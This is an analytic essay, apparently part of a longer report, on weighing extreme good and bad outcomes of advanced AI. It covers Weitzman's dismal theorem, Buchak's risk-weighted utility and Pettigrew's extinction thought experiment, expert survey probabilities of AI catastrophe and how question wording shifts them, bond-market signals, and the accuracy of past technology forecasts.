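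A simpler test avoids this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for one year costs about $850 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by more than 0.0085 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by about 0.0035 points, which is not enough. If the initial risk were 5% instead of 1%, the same spending would lower it by about 0.017 points, twice the required amount. The first projects might also reduce risk by much more than his assumptions imply, since a sensible funder would start with the most promising ones.

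The published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases it considers. That may be true, but it requires the risk to be higher, or safety work to be more effective, than in the draft's baseline. Jones has said that he cannot name exactly the right number, according to a Stanford business school article by Gilson (2026).

Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending to reduce catastrophic risks. They think it is a better basis for government policy than arguments from the value of the distant future, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. A finance ministry can use the $850 test without taking a view on people who will live in a million years, though it still needs an estimate of what safety research achieves.

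### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Jones's planner can use a single estimate of the risk, but the economist Martin Weitzman thought uncertainty about the worst outcomes could outweigh everything else in a calculation. His dismal theorem, from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), concerns how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future.

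An extra unit of consumption matters most to someone who has almost nothing. With a curvature of 2, it is worth 100 times as much to a person with a tenth of today's consumption as it is today, and 10,000 times as much to a person with a hundredth. Suppose the chance of falling to a tenth is 1%, the chance of falling to a hundredth is 0.1%, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely again. The first case adds 1% of 100, or 1, to the expected value of the extra unit, the second adds 10, and the third adds 100. Each worse case adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total is infinite.

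The distribution in this example has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. Weitzman's main contribution was to show why planners with little experience of disasters should expect fat tails. Suppose future growth follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. It could be much wider than past data suggest. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a distribution with fat tails, and no finite amount of data thins them enough to make the total finite.

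He lists "runaway computer systems" among perhaps half a dozen other dangers that the theorem might apply to, although in 2009 he considered climate change much more worrying. He was less concerned about asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. By that standard, advanced AI is an obvious candidate for a fat tail, since there is no record of how often superintelligent systems cause disasters.

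The economist William Nordhaus objects that the result depends on combining fat tails with strong risk aversion. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit to rise without limit. With a limit, the expected value is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one. Jones's models have such a limit because death has a value of 0, so people can lose no more than the value of their lives.

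Weitzman anticipated this reply and limited the loss himself. He assumed that consumption cannot fall below a level that amounts to death, and tied that level to how much people value survival. He argued that the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is. In his example, survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, and the chance of a catastrophe that ends life is 0.5%. With a curvature of 2, people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove that risk. If survival is worth only 100 times a year's consumption, which is about what studies of individual lives suggest, the same formula gives 33%.

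The critics are right that the infinity comes from the mathematical assumptions and is no guide to policy. But the change from 83% to 33% supports Weitzman's warning, because nobody can reliably measure the value of civilisation. The theorem also doesn't determine which policy would help. If both launching AI and banning it could lead to disaster, both options have fat tails, and a planner still has to compare them.

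### Whether gains have a dismal theorem too

Even if unknown disasters can dominate a calculation, unknown gains in wealth usually can't, because losses become more serious as people approach zero consumption, while each further gain matters less. If the utility function has a curvature of 2, life today is worth 6 a year and the best possible outcome is worth 7, so a fat tail of extreme wealth can add at most 1.

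Log utility has no upper limit, so the singularity in Jones's model produces an infinite gain, which justifies any risk of extinction below 100%. This closely parallels Weitzman's result, in which an unlimited loss justifies almost any sacrifice to avoid it.

The same thing happens if a planner counts lives or resources instead of consumption per person. Suppose one possible future contains ten times as many happy people as another and is one-fifth as likely. If the planner adds up happy lives, the larger future contributes twice as much to the expected value. If there is always another future ten times larger and one-fifth as likely, the total is infinite. The calculations in "Better Futures" have the same problem when value grows in proportion to resources.

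Mathematicians have known about such gambles since the 18th century. In the St Petersburg game, a player wins 1 ducat with probability 1/2, 2 ducats with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds half a ducat to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer observed in 1728 that no reasonable person would pay even 20 ducats to play.

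Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, point out that infinite expected utility contradicts the axioms of expected utility theory. They propose measures of value with an upper and a lower limit, so that an extremely improbable paradise or disaster can't determine the choice of policy by itself. The two limits need not be equally far from the present level of value, so a planner still has to judge how much better or worse life could become than it is today.

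### Risk aversion about value itself

A curved utility function makes people cautious about money because each extra dollar is worth less than the last. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people can also reasonably be cautious about value itself. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates her theory with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 compared with 49, but it seems sensible for her to choose the first.

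In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, Sheila starts from the worst result of each option. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious person might square the probability. The second reserve is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100, or 25, so she chooses the certain 49. If she used the probability itself, she would be calculating ordinary expected utility.

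The government choosing between accelerating, pacing and halting AI can use the same method. Accelerating gives a 90% chance of at least the middle outcome and a 25% chance of the good one. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.0625, so accelerating is worth −100 + 0.81 × 120 + 0.0625 × 80, or 2.2. Pacing is worth 8.0 and halting 4.4, so a government this cautious would pace AI. For accelerating, squaring raises the decision weight of catastrophe from 10% to 19% and cuts that of the good outcome from 25% to about 6%.

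Pettigrew argues that a cautious planner may have to care less, rather than more, about preventing extinction. He imagines four futures. In the best, 10 billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years. In the worst, the same number live in misery for just as long, perhaps enslaved by a small group. The other two are extinction within a century and a middling future. The best future has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, and the worst has a 1 in 10 million chance.

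Expected utility strongly favours preventing extinction here because the best future is 100 times as likely as the worst. A donation that reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 makes both futures slightly more likely and adds about a billion years of wonderful life to the expected total.

Pettigrew then supposes that the donor is moderately cautious and raises probabilities to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring them. The weight of the best future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the worst rises to about 1 in 7 million, so misery counts almost five times as much as happiness. Since preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, the donor should prefer doing nothing to preventing it, and her best option is a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. In Sheila's position, someone this cautious would prefer the certainty of seeing 35 species to a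 50% chance of seeing 100.

Pettigrew does not endorse hastening extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that longtermists have the wrong account of what is valuable or of how morality depends on it, but he takes no position on this himself. The result depends on his hypothetical probabilities. If the miserable future were 100 times less likely, the same donor would give the happy future about 20 times as much weight as the miserable one, and preventing extinction would be the best choice again.

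### Whose caution should count

Buchak argues that people should be especially careful when they choose for others, which would apply even to a donor who is not cautious herself. In Buchak's view, unless they know someone's attitude to risk, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew partly agrees. He describes eight climbers roped together below a dangerous slope, where a fall by the leader would badly injure them all. The leader cannot consult them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though she knows that five would go on and three would turn back.

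He also thinks Buchak's principle goes too far, because it would forbid a gamble on someone's behalf even if the chance that they would object were only one in a million. Governments may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider the danger too great. He would give cautious people extra influence but not a veto. On that view, AI company leaders who are happy to gamble with their own lives should not apply the same attitude to everybody else's.

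This principle is much harder to extend to the distant future. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that nobody has found a suitable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when the choice itself determines who will exist. The eight climbers exist whether they go on or turn back, so the leader can consider what each of them would want. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived a million years from now never exist, so they have no caution for the decision to respect.

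Mogensen's objection weakens the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people, but a planner may still be cautious for her own reasons. Either way, reducing the chance of permanent tyranny without raising the chance of extinction is an improvement under both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory.

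## What probabilities people give to very good and very bad outcomes

There are no past cases of superintelligence to learn from, so a planner who wants a probability for a very good or very bad outcome has to ask people what they expect or infer it from what investors do. Most surveys ask about only one of the two. The main exception is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. It surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

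### What AI researchers expect

ESPAI asks respondents to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median probability, 2016 |
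|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% |

The medians add up to only 80%, because the researcher who gave the median answer for one outcome did not give the median answer for the others. So the medians do not describe any typical researcher, and a planner can't use them directly in an expected-value calculation.

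The 20% for a very good outcome is four times the 5% for a very bad one, but the two categories are not equally extreme. The questionnaire's example of an extremely good effect was rapid growth in human flourishing. A cure for most diseases would fit that description, yet anyone who counts future generations would think it far too small to balance extinction. The 20% is also what a respondent would give by dividing 100% evenly among the five options, and people who are unsure tend to answer close to an even split, a bias that psychologists call partition dependence. The 5% is well below an even share, so it is better evidence that respondents had an opinion.

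Many AI researchers take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously, whichever way they lean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. It found that 64% gave some probability to both extremes, though 1% for each was enough to count. The answers of respondents who leaned one way are more informative. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones.

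The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was again 5% in 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9%, and the average combined probability of the two extremes also fell slightly.

Researchers answered the next survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the survey's most quoted figure is the probability researchers gave that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the same question in 2023.

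The median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. People usually answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds.

Researchers' answers vary widely around those averages. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses figures from December 2024 in which a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Superforecasters give much lower probabilities than any of these averages. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, their median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts.

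Because the answers vary so widely, it matters whether a planner uses the mean or the median. If she trusts every respondent equally, she should use the mean, which is the probability she would get on average by picking one researcher at random and believing that person. In 2023 the mean was more than three times the median, so switching from the median to the mean would more than triple her expected loss from catastrophe. She could reasonably object that the mean gives too much influence to a few people who are almost certain that catastrophe will happen.

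Chatbots give a misleading impression of agreement on this question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question using ESPAI's wording. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the researchers surveyed in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. More expensive models gave somewhat higher answers, but Kauk doubts that any of the models' answers are independent judgments, because the models probably learned from published polls. Planners who consult several models should therefore not count them as additional experts.

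### Surveys of size, direction and concern

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked panelists for the probability that AI will have reached each level of a scale by the statistician Nate Silver by 2040. The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

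| Level of AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts see about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates since LEAP first asked in the summer of 2025. The superforecasters' average level rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's barely changed.

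The scale measures how much AI changes the world, not whether the change is good. An AI that ended disease and ageing and an AI that killed everyone could both reach level 10. In response to a separate LEAP question, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public said they expect AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The experts' 57.5% is a share of people rather than a probability, and it includes everyone who expects a mild benefit. Multiplying it by their 11% therefore doesn't give a 6% chance of a very good outcome. Even the optimists expect some harm. About two-thirds of the experts think AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

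The figure for the public also varies widely between surveys. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey on AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected a positive effect. The expert figure is close to LEAP's, but the public figure is 25 points lower than LEAP's. That gap could come from differences in who was surveyed, when they were surveyed, or which answers they could choose from.

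Asking people only for the outcome they expect can hide almost everything about the probabilities they give to extreme outcomes. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and only 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. Yet Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Some of them must therefore have expected a better outcome while still giving catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The sample is small, but the pattern is the same as ESPAI's.

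Questions about people's main concern produce even lower figures. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Asked an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio, which rightly adds that this does not contradict ESPAI. A person can think extinction has a 5% chance and worry more about disinformation, which is already here. The 3% is useful for predicting what researchers will campaign about, but planners can't use it as a probability.

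*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from MIT, covers only harm. In late 2025, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions using the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. Of the 24 risks they rated, they think 18 have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual. With practical safeguards, they think five still do: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

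"Catastrophe" in this study includes outcomes far milder than the left tail, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The financial threshold is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and Hurricane Katrina passed it. The probabilities are also hard to believe when combined. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers imply a lower figure, but a planner should still treat the probabilities mainly as a ranking of the risks. Since the experts rated no benefits, she also can't use the study to decide how to divide money between preventing harm and pursuing gains.

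### Who answers

Critics of ESPAI most often point to its response rate. In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. For the 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Of those who answered an extinction question, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk negligible, only about one in 20 of the people invited would put it at 10% or more.

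Self-selection can change results by that much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using an adapted version of the ESPAI question. Before the event, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The slightly different wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about extinction, so it was not a random sample.

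In *FAQ*, her reply to the critics, Grace argues that nothing similar happened to ESPAI. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents $50. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few could have quit because of the questions on extinction. Her best evidence comes from researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no strong motive to take part, but their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

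That convincingly answers the charge that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey. But if people who have barely considered the subject give the same number as everyone else, the number may be a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but not negligible" rather than the result of a calculation.

Some bias remains. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to think extreme outcomes of either kind less likely, so the survey probably overstates the probability of both, though only a little because only about one in ten of the researchers were women. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to answer, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction. The 2024 survey probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from.

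The UCL survey is larger than ESPAI, but its response rate was only 4%. Grace, who runs ESPAI, also criticises it for reporting no effort to measure non-response bias and for apparently excluding 20% of completed answers. She is not a neutral judge, but the difference in response rates does not depend on her opinion.

### How the wording changes the answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of ESPAI's questions leads respondents towards thinking about extinction. Grace replies that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. The survey also asked about very bad outcomes in four ways, which partly tests the objection. Each respondent in 2023 saw the five-way question and one of the three questions on extinction or similar disempowerment.

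| What the 2023 survey asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad effects, as one of five options | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Grace emphasises how close the medians are, but the means support the critics more. Extinction is only one kind of extremely bad effect, so it should not be more probable than the whole category. Yet respondents gave extremely bad effects a mean probability of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from good to bad, and gave extinction a mean of 16.2% when they considered it alone. Some may have been thinking of a disaster before machines overtake people, which the five-outcome question excludes. More likely,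 a question about one outcome focuses attention on it, while a list reminds people of other possibilities.

The last row has a similar problem. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Respondents nevertheless gave it a higher median and mean, and the samples are large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a vivid cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine.

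Probabilities of very good and very bad outcomes are best compared when both come from the same question. Setting the 2016 median for extremely good effects (20%) beside the 2024 mean for extinction or similar disempowerment (about 18%) would make the two look about equally likely. But the 20% is a median from a question that listed five outcomes, while the 18% is a mean from a question about disaster alone.

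Other surveys with similar questions have produced lower numbers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions one by Zhang and colleagues in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2023 study of college graduates by Karger and colleagues, changing how the question was asked made a much larger difference. Estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers' answers shifted by the same factor, 5% would become about 1 in 20 million.

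Grace doubts that it would. She points out that only one study has found the effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other rare events, give similar or slightly higher numbers. Someone who meant one in a million would also be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. These are good reasons to think most researchers mean something like what they write. They don't show which way of asking produces more accurate answers, and Grace says nobody should treat the answers as reliable forecasts.

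ESPAI's capability forecasts contain an even larger inconsistency. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date by which they gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". In the 2024 survey the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

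Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. They suggest that respondents may have read "occupations" as including more physical work, or thought about when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines could do the job. The occupation question also came after several about particular jobs, which may have made people more cautious. These answers do not directly concern how good or bad the results will be. But if forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event can be 69 years apart, a planner should not build a policy on the difference between 5% and 10%.

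One of LEAP's results is hard to interpret. The panel's first wave of questions described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a useful assistant, while in the rapid one it writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cancer treatments. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement, stated that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. A critic objected in the comments that this misreported the responses, because the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

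That percentage can be very different from a probability. Suppose every expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to exaggerate and call it rapid. The average answer is then 23%, although nobody gives rapid progress any chance. LEAP's eighth wave avoided this confusion in its question on artificial general intelligence, which asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that it exists.

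Another weakness of offering only three scenarios is that respondents have to fit every possible future into them. Someone who expects AI progress to stop has to choose "slow", along with people who expect steady improvement. The top scenario covers both impressive research assistants and superintelligence. If people also spread their probabilities evenly because they are uncertain, each scenario starts at about a third, whatever it describes.

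Karger and colleagues used a similar menu of scenarios in their 2026 study of the economy, but asked directly for the probability of each. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, well below an equal share among the scenarios. Combined with their growth forecasts, this implies about a 1.4% chance that progress is rapid and yearly growth exceeds 6.4%. That gives planners a usable probability for an economic boom within a few years, but not for cures or extinction.

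### What interest rates can reveal

Investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong. Some economists therefore look at long-term real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, for signs of what investors believe about very good and very bad outcomes. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain why expecting either outcome should push these rates up. People who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save for the future, and people who expect it to kill them have even less. Both groups lend less and borrow more, which raises interest rates until enough of them choose to save.

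A standard approximation from growth theory combines the two effects:

r = δ + γg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, γ is the curvature of their utility function, g is the growth rate of consumption and x is the yearly chance of extinction. With an impatience of 1%, a curvature of 1, growth of 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2.5%. It rises to 7.5% if people come to expect growth of 6.5%, but also if they expect growth of 1.5% and a 5% yearly chance of extinction. A very high rate would therefore suggest that investors expected something extreme, but we couldn't tell from the rate alone whether they expected it to be good or bad.

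Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates in early 2023 were far too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within about 30 years, whether the outcome was very good or very bad. This is good evidence that investors as a group were not convinced that such AI would arrive in that time. It is much weaker evidence about whether they gave these outcomes a modest probability, because that would barely change interest rates.

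Suppose there is a probability p that within 30 years AI either kills everyone or makes people so rich that extra money is worthless to them. A 30-year bond is useless in both cases, so buyers want a higher return in the remaining cases. The extra yearly interest is −ln(1 − p)/30. If p is 50%, the rate rises by 2.3 percentage points, which would be easy to notice. If p is 10%, it rises by only 0.35 points, which an ordinary change in government borrowing could easily hide. Bond rates could therefore look almost normal even if investors agreed with the median AI researcher of 2024.

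Some very good outcomes could even push interest rates down. People who expect medicine to let them live to 150 have many more years to save for, and people who think AI will take their jobs may save more as a precaution. Heavy borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up, even if the lenders expect only a profitable new industry.

Andrews and Farboodi tried to avoid some of these problems in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at how yields on American bonds changed around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors lowered either their growth forecasts or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes, including both extinction and an end to scarcity.

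Their result could be consistent with each release being a step towards transformative AI, because bond prices respond to news and investors already expected better models before each release. If a new model was slightly less impressive than expected, yields could fall even though investors thought transformative AI more likely than they had a year earlier.

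## How well long-range forecasts of technology have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The closest substitute is the record of forecasts about other technologies made years or decades ahead. Researchers have scored several large sets of these forecasts and found hit rates for long horizons from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a hit.

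### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast from 1 (remarkable and correct) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% did.

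About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, but no other field, including health, transport, defence and aerospace, did better than 50%. The judges rated cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive business use of computers among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because their costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

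Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45% of their forecasts to come true, though 45% may be a respectable result for forecasts of this kind. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they expected 90–95% to come true. They also published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations and gave odds that imply probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought each of the first 100 was more likely than that. If they gave every innovation on the first list a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

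Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so we can't tell how surprising the correct forecasts were.

### Method and horizon

The consulting firm later called Bryce Space and Technology used a stricter rule about dates when it scored technology forecasts for the Pentagon. It counted a forecast as a hit only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

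*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of about 300 forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years were accurate, compared with 14% of those for later dates. Forecasters who extended numerical trends predicted dates best, while experts were best at predicting events that eventually happened. A follow-up with 1,055 forecasts also found that those based on numerical trends and those with short horizons were more accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

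Open Philanthropy then paid the firm to study forecasts of ten years or more, including some about population, energy and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from documents published between 1964 and 2000, among them NASA studies, United Nations reports and *Limits to Growth*. Under the same 30% rule, 152 (35%) were hits. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

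| Method | Forecasts checked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or economic models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

This time the hit rate barely changed with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the 30% rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a 30-year forecast to miss by nine, so similar hit rates suggest that the errors, measured in years, grew with the horizon.

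Experts scored 16%, below the roughly 21% expected from random guessing, so Mullins goes too far in concluding that every method beats guessing. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, not that it was better. That 16% is also a poor guide to experts in general, because all but one of the 61 forecasts came from a single RAND study published in 1964. Only about a third of the events those experts predicted had happened at all, compared with about two-thirds for forecasts based on numerical trends. Fye and colleagues' finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen therefore did not hold in this sample.

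Forecasts of the economy did worst. Only 17 of 91 (19%) were hits, compared with 37% of technology forecasts and 41% of population forecasts. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios and games, which did rather badly overall, so the method may explain part of the gap. Still, how well people live depends heavily on the economy, so planners have some reason to trust a welfare forecast less than the capability forecast behind it.

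### Why military forecasts scored 76%

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report much better results. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts, giving partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65, a gap similar to the one Albright had found.

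Kott and Perconti used a much easier test than the 30% rule. They counted a forecast as right if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it was only experimental or had arrived 15 years early. They also left out vague statements. Forecasts of whether a technology will exist can therefore be fairly good even when forecasts of its date are poor, at least for specific technologies that somebody is already trying to build.

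None of these studies counts the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. Someone who makes 20 correct forecasts but misses the most important invention still gets a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it never expected.

### Fine or poor?

Tyler Cowen and others have asked why anyone should believe forecasts about AI if earlier futurists were usually wrong. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answers that their record was better than people think. He had the firm Arb Research score the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they became famous for their stories rather than for successful predictions. The predictions in the table were made at least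 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | Hit rate if that group counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the first of the two hit rates. He was most impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that people in 2014 would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. On the predictions Arb considered difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

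The programmer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored only their specific predictions, which he read literally. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

Luu objects that Karnofsky leaves out near misses, which are still misses, but this choice changes the hit rates by at most nine percentage points (see the last column of the table). The hit rates depend more on which forecasters are chosen and how literally their predictions are read. Luu accepts that the three novelists would still do significantly better than his futurists, although he would have rejected some of the novelists' hits. One was a remark that society "may well" make full use of the computer's power to foster creativity, which no future event could prove wrong.

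Kurzweil's predictions show how much the scoring can matter, because several people have scored them.

| Scorer | Predictions | Rule | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner | 147 | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Luu | 59 | Correct as written | 7% |
| Volunteers | 105 | "True" was the commonest rating | 13% |
| Volunteers | 105 | The median rating was "true" | 6% |
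| Volunteers | 105 | The average rating was closest to "true" | 3% |

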